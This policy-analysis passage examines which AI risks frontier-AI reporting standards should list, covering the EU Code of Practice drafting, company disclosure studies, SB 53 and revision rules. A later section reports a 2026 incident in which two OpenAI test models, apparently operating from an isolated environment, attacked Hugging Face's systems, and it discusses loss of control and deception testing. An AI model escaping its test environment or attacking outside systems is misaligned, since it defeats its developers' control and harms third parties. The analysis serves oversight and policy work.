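The dispute over sexual abuse imagery differed because such imagery was never on the mandatory list. In November 2024 the drafters asked participants how to handle AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. In December they added both to a second tier of risks that signatories committed to considering. In March 2025 they renamed the tier, which now listed risks for "potential consideration". Child-protection and rights groups objected to the downgrade.

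Their case rests on harm that is already happening. Criminals can make these images with existing technology, and a developer can address the problem directly, for example by removing abusive material from its training data. Such harm would not meet the severity test in the state laws because each victim suffers separately.

The Act's wording only partly supports them. Recital 110 includes the dissemination of illegal content, but older and smaller image generators can already produce abuse imagery, so it is difficult to call the risk specific to the most advanced models. A duty limited to those models would also miss many of the tools that offenders use. Both points are reasons for a separate rule for image generators of every size, but they are a weak reason to let frontier developers ignore the subject, since a developer could report on its training data and filters without much extra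 work.

### What each side gained from the final text

Firms, by contrast, objected that the list was too broad. A general-purpose developer cannot foresee every use of its model, and for each mandatory risk it must develop scenarios, run tests, estimate the danger and write a justification. The final text requires adequate staff and access for a full evaluation, and its drafters consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks. At that rate, a team testing the four specified risks one after another would take at least 80 business days, and six risks would take at least 120. Larger firms can run the tests in parallel, but a smaller developer may not have enough specialists.

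Companies concerned about workload did not all want the same risks on the list. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, warned in *EU AI Act*, its comment on the first draft, that work on some of the draft's categories would take effort away from risks with better recent evidence behind them. It also doubted that developers could handle those risks properly by examining a model without its context. It wanted the drafters to prioritize transparency and evidence-based collaboration. Hugging Face thus agreed in part with the rights groups, and treating industry as having a single position in the consultation would hide that.

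The drafters ended up giving something to both sides.

| Firms and others who wanted a narrower list | Those who wanted fundamental rights on the list |
|---|---|
| Only four risks are always mandatory | Signatories "will draw upon" a list of other examples, including discrimination, privacy and abuse imagery |
| Discrimination did not return to the mandatory list | The drafters added a capability for serious and persistent infringement of fundamental rights as a possible source of risk |
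| Being specific to high-impact capabilities is now an "essential" characteristic of a systemic risk | Harmful manipulation again mentions democratic processes and fundamental rights |
| A firm can rule out an unlisted risk after analysing it | The examples now include public mental health and concentration of power |

The change from "potential consideration" to "will draw upon" is a gain for the rights groups because a signatory now has to start from a wider set of risks. But firms still largely control the result of the investigation. All three essential characteristics come from Article 3(65), and a developer can conclude that discrimination fails the first because it is not specific to advanced capabilities.

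OpenAI's return to manipulation in 2026 suggests how much difference a mandatory place can make. Discrimination has no comparable guarantee.

Despite the limits on the list, Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, complaining that it went far beyond the Act. Meta was objecting to the Code as a whole, so its refusal is weak evidence about the choice of these four risks.

### A questionnaire and an unpublished framework

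The OECD avoided much of this argument by asking open questions. It consulted on a draft questionnaire for the Hiroshima reporting framework, tested it in mid-2024 with 20 organisations from ten countries, and launched the final version in February 2025. Companies explain how they define, classify, identify, evaluate and address AI risks. Other questions cover security, governance, transparency and ways of marking AI-generated content.

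A pilot can reveal problems that written comments miss. For example, a company may support a question about "emerging risks" in principle, then discover that two of its departments understand the phrase differently. The OECD could find such confusion before asking anyone to publish a report. But a pilot with reporting organisations mainly tests whether they can answer the questions, and reveals much less about whether a regulator or a member of the public could use the answers.

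Open-ended questions also leave the hardest choice, which risks to report, to each company. One developer can describe discrimination at length while another defines risk in a way that excludes it, and both will have answered the question. The OECD therefore had less reason to argue over a mandatory list, but the reports are harder to compare.

The US government has not published its framework under Executive Order 14409, so outsiders cannot trace how objections changed it the way they can with the EU drafts.

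### What consultation adds to a panel

Consultation can bring in facts that a general panel is unlikely to have. A developer knows which tests it can run, a child-protection worker knows how offenders obtain images, and a lawyer may notice that a definition conflicts with the Act. The Code's drafters attributed several changes to such comments. They restored the name "loss of control" because participants found it clearer than "loss of human oversight". They also extended the retention period for serious incident records from 12 months to 36 after commenters called 12 too short.

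People who comment can also propose risks missing from the list, or question the criteria before anyone applies them. In the Delphi study, members rated 24 risks that the researchers had already chosen. The EU participants could argue about whether discrimination met the legal definition, a question that severity ratings would not have resolved.

The number of comments about a risk is a poor measure of how dangerous it is, because people choose whether to respond and an organised group can send the same letter many times. If 200 submissions asked for discrimination to stay on the list and 20 asked for its removal, the 20 might still contain the better legal argument. A panel is better for estimating severity, but consultation is more useful for finding what the estimates and definitions have missed.

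### How consultation fails

A large developer can take part more easily than a small charity, because it can assign lawyers and engineers to read each draft while the charity may have one person covering several laws. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, 27 days over Christmas and New Year to comment on the second, and 19 days to comment on the third. In *Next Steps in Addressing Systemic AI Risk*, Küsters (2025) welcomed the second draft as a significant improvement but criticised "procedural hurdles to more diverse stakeholder engagement".

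Developers also had better access to the chairs, with their own workshops during the drafting. The European Commission did not announce that the chairs planned additional workshops for civil society and for companies that build on the models until the third draft appeared. By then the drafters had already removed discrimination from the mandatory list. They had good reason to meet developers early, because they needed the developers' technical knowledge. But developers also had leverage that civil society groups lacked. The Code is voluntary, so a developer could threaten not to sign, and a Code without signatures would have embarrassed the Commission.

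Late changes make unequal resources matter more. Comments on the third draft closed on 30 March 2025, and the final text appeared more than three months later. In that time, the drafters rewrote the definition of harmful manipulation, added new examples and made specificity an essential characteristic. Some of these changes helped the critics, but the public had no fourth draft to comment on. Another full round may have been too much to ask, since it would have further delayed a Code that was already late. A ten-day comment period on changes to the list alone would have been more realistic.

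The drafters also published little explanation of their decisions. Short notes in the second and third drafts explained the main changes, and some linked a change to commenters' requests. In the note on the shortened list, the drafters gave their legal view but did not identify who had asked them to remove discrimination or respond to arguments for keeping it. The final text has no comparable notes. In their July statement, the chairs mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" without explaining which risks these had affected.

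The published texts therefore do not show whether the firms or the AI Office's lawyers persuaded the drafters, or whether the drafters simply changed their minds. The timing is consistent with all three explanations, and the drafters have no detailed record with which to rebut critics who suspect lobbying.

A public log would have made the decision easier to judge. For each risk that the drafters added, removed or redefined, it could have listed the main arguments on both sides, the kinds of organisation that made them, and the drafters' reply. For discrimination, the drafters would have needed to explain why the risk met the definition in December but not in March. The first list had only six categories, so the log would have filled only a few pages.

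## Comparing the list with what firms already disclose

Before turning a draft list into a legal duty, standard-setters should check what firms already publish, because that determines how much new information a requirement would add. Suppose nine of ten developers already publish their tests of whether their models can help with cyberattacks, but only one publishes its tests for loss of control. A duty to report on both would produce one new report on cyberattacks and nine on loss of control. The new report on cyberattacks might still matter, since the firm that chose not to publish may have the weakest tests. Current practice is also evidence of what firms can do, so if one developer already reports on loss of control, its competitors will find it hard to argue that such reporting is impossible.

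*Unmitigated?* (October 2026) is the most direct comparison of an expert panel's list with company practice. Saeri and colleagues searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for each of the Repository's 24 risks, then compared the results with the ratings from their Delphi study.

### How the researchers read 539 documents

They took the 100 largest companies by market value in December 2025 and drew another 100 at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. In early 2026 they collected an annual report from every company, plus any sustainability reports, AI policies and other official documents that discussed AI risk, 539 documents in all. In June they reached 173 of the companies by email to ask for corrections, and 16 replied.

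A keyword search produced 7,085 passages, and a language model, GPT-5.2, labelled each one with the risks it acknowledged. Human reviewers then checked the evidence and decided whether each company had acknowledged each risk. To test the labels, people also coded 500 passages independently. Agreement on whether a passage acknowledged any risk at all, measured by kappa, was 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and a person, and 0.43 to 0.72 between two people. The model did at least as well as a second person would have, but people often disagreed about what counted as acknowledging a risk.

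To count as acknowledging a risk, a company only had to recognise that it exists or is relevant, without describing any response. The study uses "AI misalignment" to mean systems that act against human goals. One passage that counted as acknowledging this risk was a statement in Alphabet's May 2024 safety framework that protection against such systems "may require additional Framework components". An acknowledgement is therefore weak evidence that a company is managing a risk, but it is more striking when a company doesn't mention the risk at all.

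The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded both this study and the Delphi study. Some companies in this study's sample also fund the MIT groups behind it, though Saeri and colleagues report that no funder influenced the results.

### What the companies acknowledged

Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62 per cent of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with a 95 per cent interval of 54 to 70 per cent. They counted each of the 100 randomly drawn companies nine times, because that sample represents the other 900. The figures imply that about 65 of the randomly drawn companies acknowledged no AI risk, since 32 + (9 × 65) is 617 out of 1,000.

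The first five risks in the table account for just over half of the acknowledgements by the 100 largest companies. The last column gives the panel's estimate of each risk's chance of causing severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody adds new safeguards.

| Risk | 100 largest companies | General-purpose AI developers among them | Panel's chance of severe or catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
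| Discrimination | 41% | 11 of 13 | 39% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 8 of 13 | 50% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 6 of 13 | 36% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 9 of 13 | 44% |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 25% | 9 of 13 | 37% |
| False information | 16% | 6 of 13 | 52% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 4 of 13 | 54% |
| AI misalignment | 2% | 2 of 13 | 39% |
| Power centralisation | 0% | 0 of 13 | 50% |
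| Competitive dynamics | 0% | 0 of 13 | 53% |

Companies did not write more about the risks that the panel considered more severe. The rank correlation between severity and acknowledgement was −0.16, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical order. With only 23 risks, the interval around this estimate runs from −0.54 to 0.28, so a moderate relationship could exist that the study missed, although Saeri and colleagues call the two uncorrelated.

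The best-known result is that 85 per cent of general-purpose developers acknowledged discrimination and 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment. With only 13 developers, a single company changes either figure by almost eight points. The gap is too large for one company to explain, since at least nine of the 13 acknowledged discrimination but not misalignment. The panel gave the two risks almost the same chance of causing severe harm, so a difference in severity doesn't explain the gap either.

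### Differences between sectors and roles

| Sector | Companies in the top 100 | Average number of risks acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Information, including software and telecoms | 18 | 7.1 |
| Computers and electronics | 14 | 3.0 |
| Finance and insurance | 21 | 2.9 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | 8 | 2.6 |
| Chemicals and pharmaceuticals | 11 | 2.4 |
| Other manufacturing, mining, construction and farming | 25 | 0.6 |
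| Other services | 3 | 0 |

Companies acknowledged a risk more often when the panel rated their sector as more vulnerable to it. Each extra point on the five-point vulnerability scale was associated with a 7.4 percentage point increase in the chance that a company acknowledged the risk. Even so, companies in "extremely vulnerable" sectors did not acknowledge the risk in 77 per cent of cases.

Technology companies may account for much of the 7.4-point figure, so it may not show that companies choose sensibly which risks to discuss. The panel rated the information sector extremely vulnerable to 22 of the 23 risks, and information companies write more about AI risk of every kind. Finance is a better test. The panel rated it extremely vulnerable to 17 risks, yet financial companies acknowledged 2.9 on average, the same as the top 100. Makers of computers and electronics, which the panel considered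 only moderately vulnerable to most risks, acknowledged slightly more.

Developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged 8.1 risks on average, compared with 4.7 for companies that supply computing infrastructure, 3.8 for developers of specialised AI and 3.0 for companies that deploy AI. Saeri and colleagues found no sign that companies were more likely to acknowledge the risks for which the panel held them most responsible. A pattern was unlikely to show up among general-purpose developers, because the panel rated their responsibility at least four out of five for every risk.

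### Risks to the company and risks from it

The study's examples suggest that many companies were warning about their own losses. PepsiCo counts under "weapons and cyberattacks" because it warned that AI could help criminals attack its computers. The 35 per cent for that category is therefore a poor measure of how many companies acknowledge that AI could help someone make a biological weapon.

"Devaluation of human creativity" has the same problem. Disney, Apple and Qualcomm count as disclosing this risk, but their passages concern copyright and other intellectual property, such as whether the law will protect work made with AI. They contain little about people such as novelists losing income to chatbots.

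Only one company in the sample, the software and information company Wolters Kluwer, acknowledged competitive dynamics. It was describing other firms when it wrote that "some vendors may be tempted to cut corners" to stay competitive.

Companies also described safeguards without linking them to risks. Of the 100 largest, 71 reported at least one measure against AI risk and 68 acknowledged a risk, so at least three reported a measure without acknowledging any risk.

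### The study of American annual reports

Companies' annual reports to the SEC show a similar emphasis. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched more than 30,000 of these 10-K filings, from over 7,000 companies, for terms such as "machine learning". The share of companies that mentioned AI in the risk section rose from 4 per cent for 2020 to 43 per cent for 2024. For 2024, 26 per cent of companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business.

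A keyword search cannot show which risks concern a company, so two of the researchers read 444 sentences from the 2024 filings of 50 companies. The sample was the 10 largest American technology companies, 20 chosen at random and 20 that had just mentioned AI as a risk for the first time. The two researchers agreed well on which sentences described legal risks (kappa 0.80) and harm to society (0.82), and less well on competitive risks (0.60).

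The ten technology companies averaged 17 sentences on legal risks, 11 on competition and eight on harm to society. Much of the language was generic, and these companies tended to attribute harm to other people's misuse or faulty data. Across all 50 companies, the researchers found nothing about dangerous capabilities, job losses, environmental harm or AI systems interacting with one another.

The filings help to explain why Saeri and colleagues found so little on competitive dynamics. Companies write a good deal about the risk of losing the AI race, but the Repository's category concerns unsafe systems released in a hurry, so these warnings do not count. A company that wrote only about lost market share and the cost of complying with new laws could appear among the 32 that acknowledged no AI risk.

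### What silence can mean

A company that doesn't disclose a risk may still have considered it. Alphabet and Amazon were among the ten technology companies whose 10-K filings contained nothing on dangerous capabilities, yet Saeri and colleagues quote passages on that subject from both companies' safety frameworks. Alphabet's framework describes a model that acquires resources and uses them to run more copies of itself.

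A more likely reason for their silence in 10-Ks is that companies must disclose only what is material to investors. Legal caution may also contribute, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest. A general warning that AI is risky can protect a company if its shares fall, but a specific admission about its own product could help someone who later sues the company. That would explain why technology companies write so readily about misuse by others.

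Many companies may be right to say nothing about some risks. A mining company that uses AI to schedule lorries, for example, has no obvious reason to discuss misalignment. All four companies that acknowledged dangerous capabilities were general-purpose developers, so four of the 13 such developers is a fairer figure for that risk than four of all 100 companies.

A regulator cannot tell which of these explanations applies from public documents alone. It could ask a sample of companies, in confidence, for their internal risk registers and compare these with the published reports. If a risk appeared in the register but not in the report, the company had decided against publishing it. If it appeared in neither, the company had probably not considered it, or had thought it too remote to write down.

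### The missing developers and the missing documents

*Unmitigated?* is weakest in its coverage of the firms that matter most for a frontier standard. Its sample contains only listed companies, so it excludes OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Its 13 developers of general-purpose models include AMD, Salesforce and China Mobile, and the researchers judged that making such models was the main AI role of only three: Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba.

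The researchers also excluded model cards and other documents about a single model, where developers would normally describe tests for deception or help with weapons. California's transparency reports are also about single models. The 15 per cent figure for misalignment therefore covers only corporate documents, and some of the other 11 developers may have reported on misalignment in a model card.

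Eligible documents included safety frameworks and reports under the OECD's Hiroshima framework. But the study quotes the first of the four versions of Alphabet's framework. Most of the documents date from 2025 or earlier, before California's law applied, so the study is useful as a baseline for measuring the law's effect but doesn't reliably show what developers publish now.

### What frontier developers' own documents contain

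Frontier developers' safety frameworks have almost the opposite emphasis to the documents of large companies in general. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by researchers at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve of these frameworks. It found that they concentrate on a few risks chosen in advance, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most scored near zero on looking for risks not yet identified. On loss of control, developers typically described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they had in place.

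The scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Low scores are unsurprising because the 65 criteria come partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Most developers could therefore promise much more by adopting practices that other developers already have.

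These frameworks already cover most of the causes in the state laws. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the state bills that became law were the more modest ones that mirrored industry practice. Such a law adds few new subjects to what the largest developers disclose. It mainly makes developers that had published nothing start disclosing, and makes it harder for the others to stop doing so.

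The second effect matters because voluntary commitments change. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of developers' safety frameworks and checked each change against the developer's own account of the revision. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment.

| | All material changes |
|---|---|
| The account did not identify the change and its direction | 64% |
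| The account missed the change entirely | 30% |

On the stricter measure, developers failed to identify 70 per cent of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52 per cent of those that strengthened one. These figures call for some caution because an Anthropic model did the first round of coding, Anthropic's framework is among those studied, and only Zhu coded the changes by hand. Still, a standard-setter who leaves a risk off the list because firms already report it is relying on documents that firms can weaken without drawing attention to the change.

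The new laws have not fully solved this. Zhu notes that Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework promises to explain revisions, in terms that closely follow SB 53, and lists changes across four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. The company has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers cannot check the list against them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, said it was too early to assess in detail how the EU and Californian requirements would affect firms' practices.

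Reports under the Hiroshima framework are another source, but a limited one. Twenty-four organisations took part in the first round, and reviewers cited by Saeri and colleagues found their answers high-level, inconsistent in scope and hard to compare.

### Two readings of the gap

Saeri and colleagues interpret the difference between their panel's ratings and companies' disclosures as neglect. They argue that companies report what threatens their own finances and leave out harms to everyone else. They propose a standard set of risks for all large companies to report, with additional risks for particular sectors and roles.

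The other reading is that the panel, which was not asked what firms should disclose, named risks on which a single firm has little to say, such as the concentration of power in the AI industry.

Each reading fits some of the risks. One way to choose between them is to check whether any firm already reports on the risk in useful detail. If one does, its competitors can't reasonably claim that nobody can report on it.

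| Risk | Developers that acknowledged it | What one firm could report | What a mandate would mainly add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 11 of 13 | Test results for its own models | Reports that readers can compare |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4 of 13 | Test results and the level at which it would act | Reports from developers that are now silent |
| AI misalignment | 2 of 13 | Tests for deception and for evading control | Reports from developers that are now silent |
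| Power centralisation | 0 of 13 | Its own size, and the terms on which others can use its models | Facts about each firm, but no view of the whole industry |
| Competitive dynamics | 0 of 13 | Its own decisions about testing and release | Answers to questions that firms have not yet faced |

For dangerous capabilities and misalignment, neglect is the better explanation, at least in corporate documents, because developers can run the tests and some have published thresholds. OpenAI's return to manipulation as a risk in 2026 also supports this explanation. For power centralisation and competitive dynamics, the second explanation is stronger. If a standard only added those headings, each firm would probably write a paragraph agreeing with them.

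Comparing the list with current practice can also lead standard-setters to require too little. If they required only what most developers already publish, compliance would be easy and few would object, but the risks that firms now omit would stay off the list. Firms that now disclose more might also cut back to the required minimum. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), which proposes what developers should reveal about models they use internally, acknowledges that developers could treat even a demanding standard as a ceiling.

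## Writing the requirement and revising it

Once standard-setters have chosen the risks, they have to write the reporting requirement and set rules for revising it. The wording determines how easily a firm can say little about a risk or leave it out. If the list of risks contains a mistake, how long it lasts depends on the revision rules.

### Four forms of mandate

| Form | What the firm must do | What a reader can compare | How a firm could avoid an awkward risk |
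|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list, as in the US state laws | Address the risks in the definition | How each firm treats the same risks | Argue that the risk falls outside the definition, or write very little about it |
| Specified risks plus a duty to find others, as in the EU Code | Assess the four specified risks and search for more | The four specified risks, and any others that several firms happen to identify | Carry out the search, then conclude that the risk is not systemic |
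| Standard set plus risks matched to sector and role | Report on the common set and on the risks assigned to firms of its kind | The common set across all firms, and the rest within a sector or role | Claim to belong to a different sector or role |
| Report or explain | Report on each listed risk or publish a reason for omitting it | Both the reports and the reasons | Give a stock excuse |

California combines a closed list with loose instructions about content. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 prescribes no standards for disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe this as a flexible framework that companies can fill in as they establish best practices. The flexibility keeps today's immature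 tests out of the statute, but it also lets two firms cover the same risk in ways that nobody can compare. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the law has no systematic way to check whether firms keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri and colleagues propose the third form, a standard set plus matched risks. They give the example of a hospital and a retailer that use the same vision model. The hospital uses it to diagnose skin cancer and could harm patients if it is less accurate on darker skin. The retailer uses it to process returned goods and could lose money to fraudsters who exploit its weaknesses. It makes sense to ask the two for different reports.

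Matching risks to a firm's role would do much less for a frontier standard. The Delphi panel held general-purpose developers highly responsible for every risk, so it would remove almost nothing from their list. It would also let large companies avoid some disclosures, because many of them build general-purpose models as a sideline and could report only under their main role. A standard that matches by role should therefore make each firm report under every role it performs.

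A duty to either report on a risk or explain why not suits risks whose place on the list is disputed. Its weakness is that firms can give a stock excuse, such as "we do not consider this risk material to our business". A standard could accept only reasons that others can check. For example, a firm might provide test results showing that its model lacks the relevant ability, or confirm that it has sent the regulator an account too dangerous to publish.

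### The Code's procedure for finding risks

The EU Code's second form depends on how firms search for further risks. Its safety chapter, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, sets out the procedure for that search.

1. The signatory compiles a list of risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It draws on the Code's examples, which include major accidents, public mental health, economic security and non-human welfare. It also takes into account outside research, its own records of incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office or the Office's scientific panel.
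2. It analyses the nature of each risk. Three characteristics are essential and come from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Six others count in favour: the risk grows with the model's capabilities, grows with its reach, strikes quickly, sets off further harm, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people do disproportionate damage.
3. It examines where the risk could come from. The Code lists 14 capabilities, such as long-term planning, and 10 tendencies, such as discriminatory bias. It also lists 13 features of a model's design and setting, such as the number of users.
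4. It decides which of the risks are systemic, then adds the four specified risks whatever the analysis showed.
5. It writes scenarios for how each risk on the final list could cause harm. These feed into the tests and estimates that follow.

Suppose a developer considers the risk that people will become emotionally dependent on its chatbot. The risk enters the list under public mental health, grows with the number of users, and may be hard to reverse. But the developer must decide whether it is specific to the most advanced capabilities. The developer could reasonably say no, because people also grow attached to simple companion apps, and the risk would then drop out. It could also reasonably say yes, because a model that remembers years of conversation and reads moods well may create a much stronger attachment. The developer makes this decision itself, and saying no involves a lot less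 work.

Even if the developer keeps the risk, it has more freedom than with a specified risk. For the four specified risks, it must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. For any other risk, it may use different criteria if such levels are unsuitable. That is sensible for emotional dependence, which probably doesn't increase in distinct steps with capability.

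The AI Office can influence the search without amending the Code. If it sends signatories evidence about emotional dependence, they must consider that evidence when they compile their lists, but they can still conclude that the risk is not systemic.

### Whether the open search adds anything

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a developer's framework might look like under the Code. METR wrote it for a hypothetical firm and does not present it as a recommendation. The firm always selects the four specified risks and uses criteria close to the Code's to select others. METR reminds developers to define risk levels for every risk they select, "not just the four key risks". A developer that copied the template would still have to apply the criteria to identify any risks beyond those four.

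Manipulation is one of the four risks that signatories must cover anyway, so OpenAI's new category of harmful manipulation doesn't show that the search for unidentified risks works. Most developers scored near zero on that search in the SaferAI study, which is also discouraging.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the search has added a risk. A signatory describes its search in the model report it sends to the AI Office. It has to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the summary needs only a high-level description of the results. A firm could therefore consider emotional dependence at length and reject it without the public finding out.

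METR's hypothetical firm goes further by promising to describe in its model cards which risks it considered and why it included or excluded each one. If the Code required this of every firm, its open search for risks would become a duty to report each risk considered or explain its exclusion, and critics could dispute a firm's reasons.

### Who can change the list

| List | Who can change it | How often | On what evidence |
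|---|---|---|---|
| The Code's four specified risks | The Commission, by revising the Code | The Code's chairs suggested regular reviews, such as every two years | The chairs wanted input from independent experts and other stakeholders |
| A signatory's longer list | The signatory | It reviews its framework at least every 12 months and usually updates the report on its most capable models every six | Incidents, near misses, new capabilities and better tests |
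| SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk | The California Legislature | Whenever it passes an amendment | Whatever legislators find persuasive |
| The RAISE Act's definition | The New York Legislature | Whenever it passes an amendment | Whatever legislators find persuasive |

The chairs also wanted a procedure for emergency updates, for use only in very rare cases.

California's yearly review of SB 53 does not cover the list of risks. Large developers must also review their frameworks every year, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). In that review, a firm can change its methods but not the statutory definition.

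Statutes can change quickly when lawmakers agree. New York replaced its likelihood test nine months before the RAISE Act was due to take effect. But SB 53 became law only after a veto and another year of negotiation, so a legislature cannot count on adding a risk soon after evidence of it appears.

Incident reports can provide evidence for revising the requirement, and the EU will collect a wider range of them than California. A signatory of the Code must report within 15 days if its model leads to a serious infringement of fundamental rights, even if the firm had decided that discrimination was not a systemic risk. Enough of these reports would give the Commission a reason to reconsider the list. SB 53 mostly limits incident reports to deaths, injuries and the catastrophic risks it already defines, so California will receive much less evidence about the risks it left out.

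### Stable lists and quick ones

A stable list lets readers follow a risk over several years. Suppose a standard requires firms to report how many people in 100 change their minds after talking to a model. A firm reports 8 in 2027 and 14 in 2028, but switched tests in between. Readers cannot tell whether the model became more persuasive or the new test is more sensitive. If the firm also runs the old test in 2028 and gets 9, readers can tell that most of the increase came from the change of test.

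The argument for revising quickly is that models change quickly. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which the length of tasks that AI agents can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, task length would grow about elevenfold between two-yearly reviews, and recent progress has been faster. A list that is sensible at one review could omit an important capability well before the next.

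Frequent revision also gives firms more chances to weaken the list. Most of the changes Zhu found in developers' voluntary frameworks weakened or removed a commitment. The Code requires a log of how and why each framework changed, which helps the AI Office, but the public may see only a summary.

Standard-setters can get most of the advantages of both stability and regular revision by separating the list of risks from the tests. The main categories could stay fixed for several years, while a technical body updated the tests annually and required one year of overlap between old and new. The body could also add a risk between reviews if an incident justified it. Removing a risk should take longer and require a published reason, since firms will usually welcome a removal and the people exposed to the risk may not notice it.

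### Automated AI research and the Carnegie report

The risk from AI systems that carry out AI research, for example, has grown since legislators wrote their lists. The EU Code covers it under loss of control, which includes models "autonomously creating or improving" other models. The state laws do not name it. Under SB 53, a developer whose models did most of the work of developing their successors would have to address this only if the developer saw a material risk of one of the listed disasters.

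The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, from November 2026, addresses how California should implement SB 53. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues identify three early choices that will shape the system for years: which companies it covers, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials identify the incident reports that need urgent attention. They also say that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and respond to recursive self-improvement, by which they mean AI fully automating AI research. This could make capabilities grow extremely rapidly.

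Several contributors have since moved to organisations with an interest in the subject. Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser to the project, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53. Two other contributors have joined Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. All five finished their work on the report before moving, and it lists their moves beside their names. Its calls for more incident reporting and outside checking would also give the AI companies more work. Any sympathy for industry is more likely to show in the report's general approach, which relies on firms to design their own safety practices.

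California's advisers made more specific proposals the same month. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, they want developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and they want the government to be able to limit the practice. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the recommendations have no force unless the legislature adopts them. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that companies publish information about trends and risks in automated research and that Congress require them to disclose how they manage those risks.

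The main objection is that there is no agreed way to measure the danger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this against a proposed framework for frontier AI, citing recursive self-improvement and loss of control. It also objects that the government would develop the evaluation methods later, together with the firms being evaluated.

A government that wants to cap automated research has to know how much is too much. A firm can report its computing use without settling that question, although the standard would still have to define what counts as automated research. If a researcher asks a model to fix one line of code, few people would call that automated research, but they might if the model ran the whole experiment. A standard could have firms report separate figures for work that people direct step by step and work that models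 carry out alone.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how the different lists work in practice. CBS News reports in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the attack came from two models, one of them unreleased, that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment.

| Standard | Does the list cover such behaviour? | Did the harm meet the threshold? | Would the firm have to report the incident? |
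|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Yes, under loss of control and cyber offence | The Code has no numerical threshold | Probably, within five days, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| California SB 53 | Yes, as evading control and as an unsupervised cyberattack | Apparently not | Only if the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe |
| New York and Illinois laws | Yes, in the same words as California | Apparently not | Neither law was in force |

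The entries on harm are tentative. News accounts of the attack mention no deaths or injuries, and nothing in them suggests damage near $1 billion.

SB 53 thus required a developer to consider beforehand whether an unsupervised model could cause a catastrophe by attacking computers, but might not have required it to report an attack that stopped short of one. Yet a warning is most useful before a catastrophe, while other developers can still fix the same weakness.

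The Code makes better use of near misses. A signatory must reassess its framework if a serious incident or near miss involving its own model or a similar one suggests that a model's risks are no longer acceptable. An escape at one company could therefore oblige its competitors to check their own safeguards.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. The claims CBS News describes rest on public nuisance and unfair competition, general legal grounds that do not depend on a list of AI risks. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state alleges the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI had chosen to test the models. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. A court may eventually decide who is right, but a lawsuit filed four months later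 is a poor substitute for an early report.

Bonta also called the attack one of 80 known incidents. If many of the others did little physical or financial harm, SB 53's thresholds would have excluded them from the state's incident reports as well. California's advisers want to widen incident reporting and shorten the usual deadline from 15 days to 48 hours.

A wider duty would need careful wording. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a 2022 federal law requires reports of cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, but that four years later "reportable incident" still had no settled definition. An AI standard could start by requiring firms to report any case where a model gains access, without permission, to a computer system outside its test environment. Such an event is easier to recognise, and the firm would report it whether or not anyone had yet calculated the damage.

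### Public and confidential reports

A full account of such an attack could help somebody repeat it. Ordinary model reports under the Code could also contain dangerous information. For example, they must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and samples from a test of knowledge about pathogens might be dangerous. Signatories therefore send the AI Office a full report, redacted only where national security law requires it, and can remove sensitive details from anything they publish.

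The conclusions are usually safer to publish than the method. For a weapons test, a firm could state who ran it, whether the model reached a capability level the firm had set in advance, and what the firm did as a result. It would give the tasks and the model's answers only to the regulator. After an escape, the firm could publish the date, the harm and the kind of safeguard that failed, and keep the exploited weakness confidential until the affected companies had fixed it.

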